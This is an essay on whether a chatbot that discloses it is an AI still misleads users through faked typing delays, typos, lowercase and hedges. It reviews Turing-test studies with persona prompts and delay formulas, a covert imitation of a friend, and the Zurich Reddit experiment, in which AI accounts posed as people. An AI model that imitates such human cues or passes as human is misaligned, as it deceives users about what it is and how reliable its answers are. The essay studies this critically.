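# Is it deceptive for a disclosed AI to imitate human timing and typing?

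## Humanlike cues from agents that say they are AI

Humanlike cues in AI chat are features of timing or style, such as a pause before a reply or a misspelled word, from which a reader infers something about the sender. When two people chat online, these cues appear because people need time to read and type, hit the wrong key, skip capitals when they are in a hurry, and write "hmm" when they are unsure. Chatbots don't type on a keyboard, but they show the same features, sometimes because a developer programmed a pause, a company asked for a casual tone, or the underlying language model picked up the habit from human writing.

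Some of these agents clearly tell users that they are AI but keep their humanlike cues, often by design. Tsiakas and Schneegass, researchers at TU Delft, write that response speed can vary artificially "to create certain impressions on users". A customer who has read the disclosure knows that no human is replying, which seems to rule out deception. The dispute is over whether such impressions can still mislead that customer, and if so about what.

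Suppose a shop's AI assistant opens a chat with "I'm an AI", and a customer asks when an order will ship. Moving dots appear for eight seconds, followed by three short messages: "let me chekc", "*check" and "hmm i think it ships friday". The disclosure is true and came first, so an attentive customer does not expect to be dealing with a shop worker. But nobody mistyped "chekc", and the customer cannot tell from the screen whether the program spent the eight seconds looking up the order, or whether the order record leaves any doubt about Friday.

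### The four cues

A response delay is the time between a user's message and the start of the reply, whether the system needed that time or a designer added it. A typing indicator is the row of moving dots, or a line such as "is typing", shown before a reply arrives. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) tested response delays in a laboratory experiment with a chatbot that recommended mobile phone plans. At full speed, the chatbot replied within 200 to 400 milliseconds. The slowed version waited 2.3 seconds on average. For some participants, the wait was the same before every message. For others, a formula set the wait according to the complexity of the text, so a greeting came almost at once and a long sentence could take up to four seconds.

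Companies delay chatbot replies outside the laboratory too. The airline Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it answered instantly. But when a current language model needs many seconds to search a database or work through a problem, the typing dots reflect a real delay.

A typo is the kind of misspelling a slipped finger produces. The writer can leave it or correct it, which in chat often means sending the right word in a new message with an asterisk. The correction makes the typo more noticeable, and it looks as if somebody reread the line.

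Lowercase and casual spelling ("i think", "friday", "u" for "you") are a weaker sign that a human is typing. People write this way by choice as well as in haste, and a company may want the style only because its customers write that way.

The remaining cue is word choice. A hedge, such as "i think" or "probably", expresses doubt. A filler, such as "hmm", adds no content and suggests someone pausing to think. Apart from the date itself, "i think" is the part of the assistant's messages that bears most directly on what the customer should do next. It ordinarily means that Friday is likely but not certain, so a customer who needs the parcel by Saturday might order elsewhere.

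### From the imitation game to the shop

Pauses and mistakes were part of the discussion of machine conversation before any machine could converse. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the computer from the person. He illustrated it with a short dialogue. Asked for the sum of 34957 and 70764, the answerer pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a person adding on paper would make the same error by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column. Asked a chess question next, the answerer takes 15 seconds to find a checkmate in one move.

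Turing does not comment on the wrong sum in the dialogue or identify the answerer as a person or a machine. Either way, the pause and the error fit the game, because the judge could easily have identified a partner that added two five-digit numbers instantly and correctly as a machine.

Programmers imitated human typing in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on Turing's game and first held on November 8, 1991, at the Computer Museum in Boston. Shieber, who served as a referee, describes the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges chatted for about seven minutes each with six programs and two people, then ranked all eight from least to most human. Five judged the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, to be human. Its messages contain "pre]fer" for "prefer" and "therfore" for "therefore". In the excerpts Shieber prints, its replies arrive 61 to 85 seconds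 after the judge's line, though the timestamps do not show how much of that delay was imitation typing.

Shieber complained that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". But the typos don't explain the whole result. Each entrant could choose a topic, and Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", which gave the program an excuse for almost any nonsense. Shieber thought this choice was the cleverest part of the entry. Nobody tested how many judges the program would have fooled without the typos.

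The rules of the contest made such tricks hard to avoid. Jason Hutchens, who entered two programs in 1996, explained that the judges could watch each message as it appeared on the screen, so if a program produced its text in one burst, they would know it was a program before reading a word. His paper *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997) lists typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors among the things an entrant had to simulate to have a chance. An earlier contestant had gone further and made a program type so slowly that a judge could ask it only one or two questions in a session. Hutchens regretted all this because he believed Turing had meant the judge to go by language alone, though that reading fits poorly with the two timed pauses in Turing's own sample dialogue.

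In these contests, as in the Turing tests that researchers now run on language models, the cues are meant to make the judge believe that a person is typing. The judges know that some of their partners are programs and are trying to identify them. The shop's assistant, by contrast, discloses that it is an AI in its first line and still makes the typo. If the typo affects the customer, it does so even though the customer already knows that the assistant is a machine.

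### Social responses to known machines

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". In psychology, "mindlessly" means following a familiar script without asking whether it fits the case. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the experiments behind this approach, which is known as "computers are social actors". People returned a computer's politeness, brought gendered expectations to computers with gender cues, and favoured computers on their own team, even while explicitly denying that computers warranted social treatment.

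The participants were polite to the computers without mistaking them for people. Their politeness did not follow from what they believed about the machines, so it is not evidence that they thought the computers were human.

The best-known of the experiments, published in 1994, shows that people can respond socially to a computer with few humanlike cues. A desktop computer gave each participant 20 facts about American culture and a 12-question test, then praised its own performance as a tutor. Some participants rated the computer on the same machine, others on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.5 from the second, much as people are kinder about a colleague who is in the room. The computer had no face or voice, and its on-screen text used "this computer", never "I".

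Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment as closely as possible and did not find the effect. Both groups rated the computer 5.7. The replication had 132 participants, while the original comparison had ten in each condition. Heyselaar suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, in which case the effect would be temporary for chatbots too. Another possibility Heyselaar raises is that people now assume computers share data over the internet, so those who gave their ratings on a second computer may also have been polite in case their ratings reached the first one. One replication on one kind of politeness can't show which explanation is right, but it counts heavily against the claim by the founders of the approach that everybody responds this way automatically, regardless of experience.

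Humanlike cues still have an effect in chatbots, though a modest one on average. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled 142 papers with 41,642 participants in which experimenters had made text chatbots more or less humanlike. The more humanlike versions drew more favourable responses by 0.36 of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual convention. This figure covers humanlike cues in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of typos or pauses specifically. People can also be polite to a chatbot without regarding it as a person. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* compared how people deal with artificial agents and with each other, and found notable differences in prosocial and moral behaviour and in how people perceived their partner.

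### What the two scales measure

Most experiments on humanlike cues measure their effect with questionnaires that score perceived humanness, social presence, or both. Perceived humanness is how human an agent seems, and social presence is the sense of contact with another social being. *Faster Is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) reports an online customer-service experiment in which a chatbot with response delays scored higher on both than one that replied almost instantly.

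In the 2022 experiment, participants rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "I felt a sense of human contact in the chatbot", and the other four replaced "human contact" with personalness, sociability, human warmth and human sensitivity. None of the statements is about whether the agent was a person, and all five, as Gnewuch and colleagues print them in their appendix, end with the words "in the chatbot". Participants who agreed were therefore describing what they felt in a chatbot, so the wording does not support the conclusion that the delay made people think they were talking to a human.

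The experimenters had also told everyone beforehand that they would be chatting with a chatbot, not a human. Among people who had never used a chatbot, the average social presence score was 3.12 with instant replies and 3.80 with delayed ones. Among people who had used one before, it was 4.25 with instant replies and 3.74 with delayed ones. So a delay can change how a conversation feels even to people who know they are talking to a chatbot, and the direction of the change depends on whether they have used one before. But even with delayed replies, the newcomers' average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they leaned slightly towards disagreeing that they had felt human contact.

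Ratings of perceived humanness can also be misread as evidence that participants took an agent for a person, perhaps more easily because of the measure's name. A visitor can rate a wax figure as very lifelike while knowing that it is wax. An experimenter has to ask participants directly whether they thought the agent was a person.

Likewise, a low score doesn't show that a customer wasn't misled. A customer might find the shop's assistant cold, give it a 2 for warmth, and still be sure that it spent eight seconds going through the warehouse records. Neither score measures that belief. Some evidence suggests that people form such beliefs. Researchers at New York University told Washington Square News (2026), the university's student paper, that participants tended to find identical chatbot answers less thoughtful when they came after only two seconds.

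The disclosure in the shop's chat rules out the belief that a person is there. The cues might still lead the customer to believe that something was typing, that the answer took effort, that there is real doubt about Friday, or that a mind had that doubt. "I'm an AI" does not obviously contradict any of these. Can customers who know what the agent is still be misled about what it was doing and how far to rely on its answer?

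## The same cues when nothing is disclosed

If the shop's assistant drops the line "I'm an AI" but keeps the dots, the typo and the hesitant answer, the customer will probably think a shop worker is writing. If the shop set up the dots and the typo to create that impression, few people would hesitate to call it deception. The shop knows that no worker is there, wants the customer to believe otherwise, and does nothing to correct the belief.

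A customer who thinks the shop worker is replying will also assume that the typing, effort and doubt are real. Once the assistant discloses that it is an AI, the customer needs another reason to believe any of these are real. So evidence that typos and pauses help an undisclosed program pass as a person does not directly apply to a disclosed one. It does show which cues people take as signs of a person, and how reliable those cues are.

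### Turing tests with a persona

The clearest evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Both the person and the program tried to seem human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people paid to take part through the website Prolific, and they took turns as judge and human partner. Because the judge had to choose one, a program that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen as the person about half the time.

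The language models played with one of two prompts, which are written instructions a model receives before a conversation. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The other added a persona that used slang. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) quotes its opening, which describes a "19 year old who is into internet culture and video games", a bit nerdy and introverted, who doesn't try very hard to convince anyone and doesn't know much about the world.

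An earlier persona, from Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, goes into more detail about typing. The prompt tells the model that "you type mostly in lowercase and rarely use punctuation", and that its spelling suffers because it types so quickly. The model should never write a full sentence when a word or two will do, and should keep most messages under 30 characters. The prompt also makes it sassy, bad at maths and willing to admit ignorance.

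The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human. ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and the researchers included it to check that judges were paying attention.

| Program | Time limit | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 minutes | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% | not tested |
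| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 15 minutes | not tested | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | not applicable |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person in almost three games out of four. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 preprint by Jones and Bergen, had already reported this result. Without the persona, judges usually identified the human correctly. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but they still chose the GPT-4.5 persona over a fellow student 69% of the time.

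Five minutes is short, so the researchers later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, just above what guessing would produce. The extra time didn't help judges recognize the persona as an AI, but the researchers didn't test GPT-5 without the persona in this round, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

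### The delay rule

An instant reply would have given the programs away, so Jones and Bergen delayed every message. The formula in their 2024 paper adds up four amounts of time, in seconds:

delay = 1 + 0.3 × characters in the reply + 0.03 × characters in the message it answers + thinking time

The 1 sets a minimum wait. The next term imitates typing at 0.3 seconds per character, or about 40 words a minute. The third term imitates reading at ten times that speed. Both rates vary slightly at random from message to message. The thinking time is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that gives mostly short waits and occasionally a long one.

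For a 60-character reply to a 40-character message, the formula adds a 1-second minimum, 18 seconds of typing and 1.2 seconds of reading, which makes 20.2 seconds before any thinking time. It gives the thinking time as Γ(2.5, 0.25), which averages about 0.6 seconds if 0.25 is a scale parameter and 10 seconds if it is a rate parameter. The total delay is therefore roughly 21 or 30 seconds, and simulated typing accounts for most of it in both cases.

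The 2026 test also delayed messages according to the length of the reply and of the message before it, with or without the persona. This delay rule therefore can't explain the jump from 36% to 73%, though it may have contributed indirectly, since a persona that writes shorter replies also sends them sooner. In the earlier tests, a typing animation appeared two to five seconds after the judge's message whether the partner was a person or a program, so it couldn't help judges tell which they were talking to.

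Judges noticed slow replies and drew opposite conclusions from them. In the 2024 test, one was completely sure that GPT-4 was a person because it took a while to look up Addis Ababa. Another was just as sure that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies took so long. None of these tests included a program without the delay, so they cannot show how many judges the delay persuaded. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024), a paper on simulated typing, calls for research that tests delays while deliberately keeping participants unsure whether they are facing a machine.

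### When nobody expects a machine

A judge in a Turing test knows that one partner is a program. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's news release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, but the judges have agreed to play. People who don't know a machine is involved are more like the shop's customer.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, created such a situation with the approval of their university's ethics board. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats with two people under aliases, one a friend and the other someone imitating that friend. For 20 friends of the lead author, the researchers secretly replaced one player with a language model that imitated him, using ten years of his messages. After each incoming message, the program waited at least ten seconds, then showed its reply character by character at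 40 words a minute. Its replies took about 25 seconds in total, while the human players took 35 seconds on average, with a median of 26.

The judges chose the program over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 games, and over the author himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 participants said they had suspected it, and none of the six mentioned timing. The delay may have been convincing, or people may pay little attention to timing, since players in an earlier round of all-human games rarely used reply speed to work out who was writing. Several participants noticed that the program overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and "Yo bruh" three times.

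The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit went further, because its subjects had not agreed to take part in any study. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some accounts claimed false life histories, and one posed as a rape survivor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, to widespread anger. According to the researchers' draft, no user had said they suspected that an AI was writing the comments.

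This was a clear case of passing as human, but it provides almost no evidence about pauses or typing dots, because a forum comment appears all at once and readers never see how long it took to write. The accounts also stated falsehoods outright, so their deception did not depend on readers drawing conclusions from style.

### Traces of automated accounts

Researchers who look for social bots, automated social media accounts that pose as people, have long treated timing as evidence. People post in bursts, mostly during waking hours, while a program can post evenly around the clock. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) therefore measures how an account's posts are spread over the day and the week. Another measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. It is near zero for an account that posts every hour on the hour.

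*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) describes how a researcher applied this measure to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Low variation suggested that an agent was running on a schedule, and irregular gaps suggested that a person was prompting it. A language model wrote the posts in both cases, so timing was evidence of whether a person had prompted the agent, but not of whether a person had chosen the words. Seeing such a rhythm also takes a long record of activity, and the shop's customer sees only three messages.

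Style is a weak guide too. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compares human social media posts with posts from a small language model. The people misspelled only slightly more words, so spelling barely helped to tell the two apart. Length helped much more because the model's posts were nearly twice as long, but further training removed most of that difference. Wang, Lin and Wang (2026) note in *TRACE-Bot* that bots running on language models adapt their wording and behaviour to resemble people, so newer bots weaken both kinds of evidence.

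### How much the texture contributes

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success, but it changed the model's character, attitude and apparent knowledge as well as its typing. The judges' explanations give some idea of what mattered. In the 2026 test, 27% of their reasons concerned linguistic style (one was "they had a typo"), and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. In the 2024 test, 43% of the reasons concerned style, including spelling, capitals and tone.

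People don't always know what persuaded them, though, and some judges wrote only that they could "just tell". In 2024, spelling mistakes and an informal tone were among the main reasons judges gave for calling a partner human, but judges also called partners AI because they seemed too informal or appeared to be forcing a persona. In the 2026 test, the judges who were right most often had looked at how directly a partner handled questions, or at whether the partner lacked knowledge that an AI would have.

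The closest thing to a test of typos alone is a small experiment by Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. In this public online test, each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. For three personas, the researchers changed only how many spelling and grammar errors the prompt asked for:

- GPT-4 passed in 24% of 90 games with few errors and in 20% of 90 games with none.
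- A second persona passed in 39% of 90 games with many errors and in 12% of 16 games with some.
- The most successful persona passed in 50% of 854 games with some errors and in 35% of 57 games with few.

The personas with more errors did better each time, but the first difference is tiny and the other two rest on small groups. The most successful persona fell from 50% to 30% when the researchers lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. If a change unrelated to typos can move the result by 20 points, a gap of 15 is hard to attribute to the typos. The researchers had also created that persona by revising the one with many errors and telling it to be *less* informal.

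In the 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen ask whether the models won by "cheap tricks", such as grammar and vocabulary that judges would not expect from an AI. They answer that tricks of style can't fully explain the wins. Every verdict compares a program with a real person, so a passable imitation isn't enough, and a successful program has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. But if judges give a lot of weight to style, a program that matches their idea of casual typing could still beat a person who writes in full sentences. Jones and Bergen come close to conceding this when they suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

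*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same conversations in a way that separates the effect of the words from the effect of the waiting. It gave AI models 557 pairs of transcripts and asked which conversation in each pair had a human partner. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of cases when the program had no persona and in 59% when it had one. The original human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40% on the same pairs. Claude never had to wait for a reply, so the persona's words were enough to mislead it. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was about as accurate with the persona as without it. The persona seems to have changed the features that readers rely on but left other signs of machine writing in place.

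AI judges are not always good at spotting other AIs. In a study reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

People can learn to give style less weight. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had middle-school students play a chat game against AI doubles of themselves and their classmates. The software composed a plain answer, such as "No, I am the real Carlos", then rewrote it in the student's style as "nah fam its me fr fr". The rewrite added no evidence that the speaker was the real Carlos. Over repeated games the students got better at finding the doubles, even as the imitation improved, because they relied less on wording and more on what they knew about each other. The study was small and had no version without the rewriting step, so it does not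 measure how many students the slang fooled.

Judges treat typos, casual spelling and slow replies as signs of a person, and a persona that includes such features can make a hidden program much more convincing. It is still unknown how much of that effect comes from the typing itself. These cues are weak evidence of a person, because a program can produce typos with a line in its prompt and pauses with a short formula.

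## What a delay or a typo tells the reader

The shop's assistant never states that anything was typing or that it spent eight seconds looking up the order, but a customer may believe both. People infer things they weren't told in at least two ways. They ask why a cooperative speaker would say this particular thing, or they ask what normally causes what they see. The philosopher Paul Grice wrote the classic accounts of both. The four cues do not all lead to the same kind of inference.

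### Implicature

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice imagines two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The listener may gather that the friend is the sort of person who would be tempted to steal, though the speaker hasn't said so. Grice calls what a speaker conveys without saying it an implicature.

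Listeners can work out implicatures because they treat conversation as a joint activity. Grice's cooperative principle tells speakers to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Four groups of maxims fill this in:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
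- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

People have similar expectations when they work together without talking. Grice writes that if he needs four screws while mending a car, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. He also expects the helper to work with "reasonable dispatch", which is relevant to the eight-second wait.

Grice's simplest example starts with a driver, standing beside a stationary car, who says "I am out of petrol". A passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can reason as follows:

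1. The passer-by said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that the passer-by is being uncooperative, so the remark should be relevant to my need for petrol.
3. It would not be relevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed or had no petrol.
4. So the passer-by must think that the garage is open and has petrol, or at least that it may.
5. The passer-by knows that I can work this out and has done nothing to stop me.
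6. So the passer-by has implicated that I can probably get petrol there.

If the passer-by knows that the garage has run out of petrol, the remark is still true, but the driver will walk there for nothing. Grice notes that an implicature can be false when the words are true, and that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim may mislead. Speakers can cancel an implicature by making clear that they don't mean it.

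The assistant's "i think it ships friday" works much like another of his examples. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague to plan a route with, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't name one without evidence. The shop's customer wants a date, and a cooperative assistant that had found a firm one would give it, so adding "i think" suggests weaker evidence. If the order record lists Friday without qualification, the customer has reasoned soundly to a false conclusion.

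### Natural and non-natural meaning

The typo does not fit this pattern. A customer who reads "let me chekc" takes the swapped letters for an accident and doesn't look for something a cooperative speaker meant by them. If the customer thinks about the typo at all, it is about what caused it.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separates two ways of meaning something. A patient's spots can mean measles because measles causes them, though nobody means anything by them. Grice calls this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full only because the conductor uses them to tell people so. Grice calls this non-natural meaning.

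The two kinds of meaning differ in whether what is meant has to be true. The conductor's three rings mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake, but if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles, whatever the doctor thought.

In Grice's account of non-natural meaning, a person means something by an utterance, roughly, if they intend it to produce a belief or other effect in an audience *by means of* the audience's recognition of that intention. To show why recognition matters, he imagines leaving another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect its owner. The aim is to produce a belief, but the handkerchief does not mean "he did it" as a sentence would. The plan also fails if the detective realises why the handkerchief is there.

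A person's typo is a natural and fairly specific sign of typing. *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve* describes how skilled typists activate all the keystrokes of a word in parallel and carry them out with some overlap in time. The finger heading for the k in "check" can therefore arrive before the one heading for the second c. Such swaps are regular enough that *Central Control of Timing in Skilled Typing* analyses a collection of them, with "teh" as the representative example. So "chekc" normally indicates that someone typed the word on a keyboard, whether or not they meant anything by the typo.

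A typo that a designer has asked for looks like a real one, but nobody typed it. By Grice's strict test, it does not naturally mean that someone was typing, because something can naturally mean only what is true. It imitates a typo that would have meant this, so it is a faked natural sign, like a handkerchief planted to incriminate its owner, rather than a misleading remark.

A manufactured typo works only while the reader thinks it is accidental. If the customer learns that the shop inserted it on purpose, it is no longer a reason to believe the message was typed. A hedge works because the reader takes it as intended, so a customer who learns that the assistant's "i think" was a deliberate warning about the date will believe more strongly that the date is uncertain.

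Some typos are exceptions. People sometimes write "teh" as a joke and want readers to see that they did it deliberately, so the misspelling conveys tone. A language model may also produce a typo that nobody asked for, because its training text contained many. The customer may still draw the same false conclusion from it as from a planted one.

### Delays, lowercase and "hmm"

The correction, "*check", has both kinds of meaning. By convention, the asterisk marks "check" as the intended word, which is accurate. But a correction also suggests that the writer reread the message. That never happened, so the correction is a second faked sign, supporting the faked typo.

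A delay is a natural sign of work if work causes it. When the assistant needs eight seconds to search the order records, a customer who infers a search is right. But if the answer was ready at once and a timer held it back, the delay imitates the effect of work. Grice's expectation of reasonable dispatch strengthens the inference, since a helpful partner would not keep anyone waiting for no reason. This resembles the reasoning behind an implicature, but an artificial delay fails the same test as the typo, because the wait is no longer evidence of a search once the customer knows about the timer.

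The moving dots are harder to classify, because engineers gave this signal an explicit meaning. *Indication of Message Composition for Instant Messaging* (Schulzrinne, 2005) sets out an internet standard for it. When a user starts composing a message, the chat software automatically sends the other side a status of "active". If the user stops for 15 seconds (the default setting), the status changes to "idle". The signal is meant to keep the person waiting from thinking that the other person has left or that it is their own turn to write.

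So the dots have an agreed meaning, like the rings on the bus, but the user's activity triggers them without the user deciding to tell anyone. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that Grice's line is at least blurred, because some instruments display information in conventional symbols. People agreed on what the marks on a car's fuel gauge stand for, for example, but the needle is informative only because the fuel level moves it.

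Schulzrinne's standard covers any kind of composing, including recording a voice message, so it does not require typing. A language model that is still generating its reply could arguably count as composing, and dots shown during that time would then be accurate by the standard. Dots shown while a timer holds back a finished reply are false even by that broad definition.

Lowercase is mostly a convention for an informal tone, and only a weak natural sign of haste. A customer who learns that the shop chose the style will drop any impression of hurried typing but still see the chat as informal. That impression is true, because the shop intended the chat to be informal.

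The "hmm" resembles a frown, a case Grice found somewhat difficult. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, but a deliberate one can convey displeasure only if the onlooker takes it as meant to. In speech, "hmm" often slips out like a spontaneous frown. In a chat, a person has to type it and press send, so it is usually closer to a deliberate frown, a way of telling the reader "I'm considering this". A reader who is used to hearing "hmm" may still take it as an involuntary sign of thinking.

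### Why people trust what seems unintended

The sociologist Erving Goffman studied how people control what others infer about them, which he called impression management. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), he distinguished the expressions a person gives from the expressions a person gives off. People give expressions mainly in words, which they openly use to convey information. They give off expressions through behaviour that others treat as a symptom, assuming the person had some reason for it other than conveying that information. Goffman called it deceit when people intentionally misinform others through the expressions they give, and feigning when they do so through the expressions they give off.

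Goffman's distinction overlaps with Grice's but is about how observers treat behaviour. Observers know that people like to present themselves favourably and that words are easy to control, so they check the words against behaviour that seems harder to control. On the Shetland island where Goffman did fieldwork, a crofter's wife would watch how quickly a visitor lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed, to find out whether he meant his praise of her cooking.

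People are less suspicious of behaviour that seems unintended, so anyone who can control such behaviour has much to gain. Goffman describes islanders who liked to watch from their dark cottages as a neighbour approached and put on a sociable face just before reaching the door. Some visitors realised this and started smiling a long way from the house. Goffman calls this "calculated unintentionality", a phrase that also fits a programmed typo well. The shop tells the customer that the assistant is an AI, but the typo and the pause appear to be unintended effects of the assistant's work. A customer who believes the disclosure can still take the pause as real evidence of a search.

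Goffman thought the observer would usually keep the advantage, because people are better at seeing through a performance than at controlling their own behaviour. This is less reassuring in a chat, where the customer sees only text and timing and the shop can control both. A dinner guest has to manage his face, hands and appetite at once, while a developer can set the length of every pause in advance. Imitations do go wrong, as when friends of the impersonated author noticed that the program used too many emojis, but those friends knew how the author wrote, and the shop's customer has nothing to compare the assistant with.

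### Five beliefs a cue can produce

The cues in the shop's chat could lead the customer to five beliefs, which this report calls target beliefs. Each would be true under different conditions:

- **A person is there.** This is true only if a human is writing the replies, and the disclosure denies it.
- **Someone is typing.** This is true only if somebody is producing the text key by key. It is false of any language model, however slowly the words appear.
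- **The answer took effort.** This can be true of a machine. It depends on whether the assistant searched records or worked through a problem in the time it appeared to be doing so.
- **The speaker is in doubt.** For the customer's purposes, this is true if the evidence leaves a real chance that the order won't ship on Friday. A program can report such a chance accurately without feeling unsure.
- **There is a mind that cares.** This requires something that minds whether the customer gets the right answer. Whether any AI does is disputed, and a typed "hmm" can't settle it.

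The table lists the beliefs each cue could support. It omits the belief that a person is there, because the disclosure rules that out.

| Cue | How it conveys something | Beliefs it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-second wait | Natural sign of work, faked if a timer adds it | Effort, perhaps doubt |
| Moving dots | Agreed signal that composing normally triggers | Typing, effort |
| "chekc" | Faked natural sign | Typing |
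| "*check" | Accurate message about the intended word, with a faked sign of rereading | Typing, effort, a mind that cares |
| Lowercase | Mostly a convention of tone | Typing, weakly |
| "hmm" | Message that the sender is considering, or a symptom of it | Effort, doubt, a mind that cares |
| "i think" | Implicature | Doubt |

These beliefs are possibilities that follow from how each cue works, and only experiments can show how often customers form them. The belief that the assistant uses a keyboard is the most obviously false, but it is probably not the most harmful, because it gives a customer little reason to act differently. A customer who wrongly believes that the assistant checked the warehouse may rely too much on the answer, and one who wrongly doubts the answer about Friday may go to another shop.

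### Does an implicature need a speaker?

Grice's account of implicature is about speakers who have thoughts and intend to convey them. An AI may have no thoughts or intentions, in which case it seems wrong to say it implicates anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, denying that a language model's sentences have even a literal meaning. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", they argue, her intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. In their view, a language model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its words mean.

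This objection applies to the hedge, and to "hmm" when the reader takes it as a message. It doesn't affect the typo or the delay, which can be evidence without anyone intending them to be, as smoke is evidence of fire. A customer who takes a wait as the effect of a search is reasoning about causes.

One reply is that the designer is the speaker. Grice considers traffic lights, where a red light means that traffic must stop. He finds "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions" here, even though it would be odd to say that the local authority meant this by one particular change of the light. Similarly, a company that instructs its assistant to sound casual and slightly unsure is responsible for a policy of hedging. But nobody at the company looked at this customer's order and judged that Friday was doubtful, so the designer's intention explains the tone better than it explains the particular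 message.

The company's intention matters even less if the model picked up the habit in training. But in Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature, it is enough that the speaker is "at least willing to allow me to think" the thing implied. A company that has read the transcripts and left the hedges in comes close to that willingness.

The other reply is that the reader's inference is enough. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that words keep their ordinary meaning whatever the speaker intends. Someone who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family felidae" has said something false about rats. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as moves in chess even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules. On this view, "i think it ships friday" has its usual literal meaning. However,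 they leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by its sentences, and under Grice's definition it would have to for there to be an implicature.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye supply the missing step, despite their conclusion. They explain that model outputs seem meaningful because readers treat the text as if a competent, rational and cooperative speaker had produced it. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about a bat, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because only the animal would be relevant. This is the reasoning Grice described, applied without a speaker. It would lead the shop's customer from "i think" to doubt about Friday, whoever is right about the model. For an AI, an implicature can be what a reader works out by treating it as a cooperative speaker.

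Readers adjust such inferences based on what they believe about the speaker. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments on this. One used sentences such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", which is odd because "all" would also be true. People thought such sentences made more sense when they believed the speaker was not a native English speaker. Listeners also interpreted hesitations differently depending on who was speaking.

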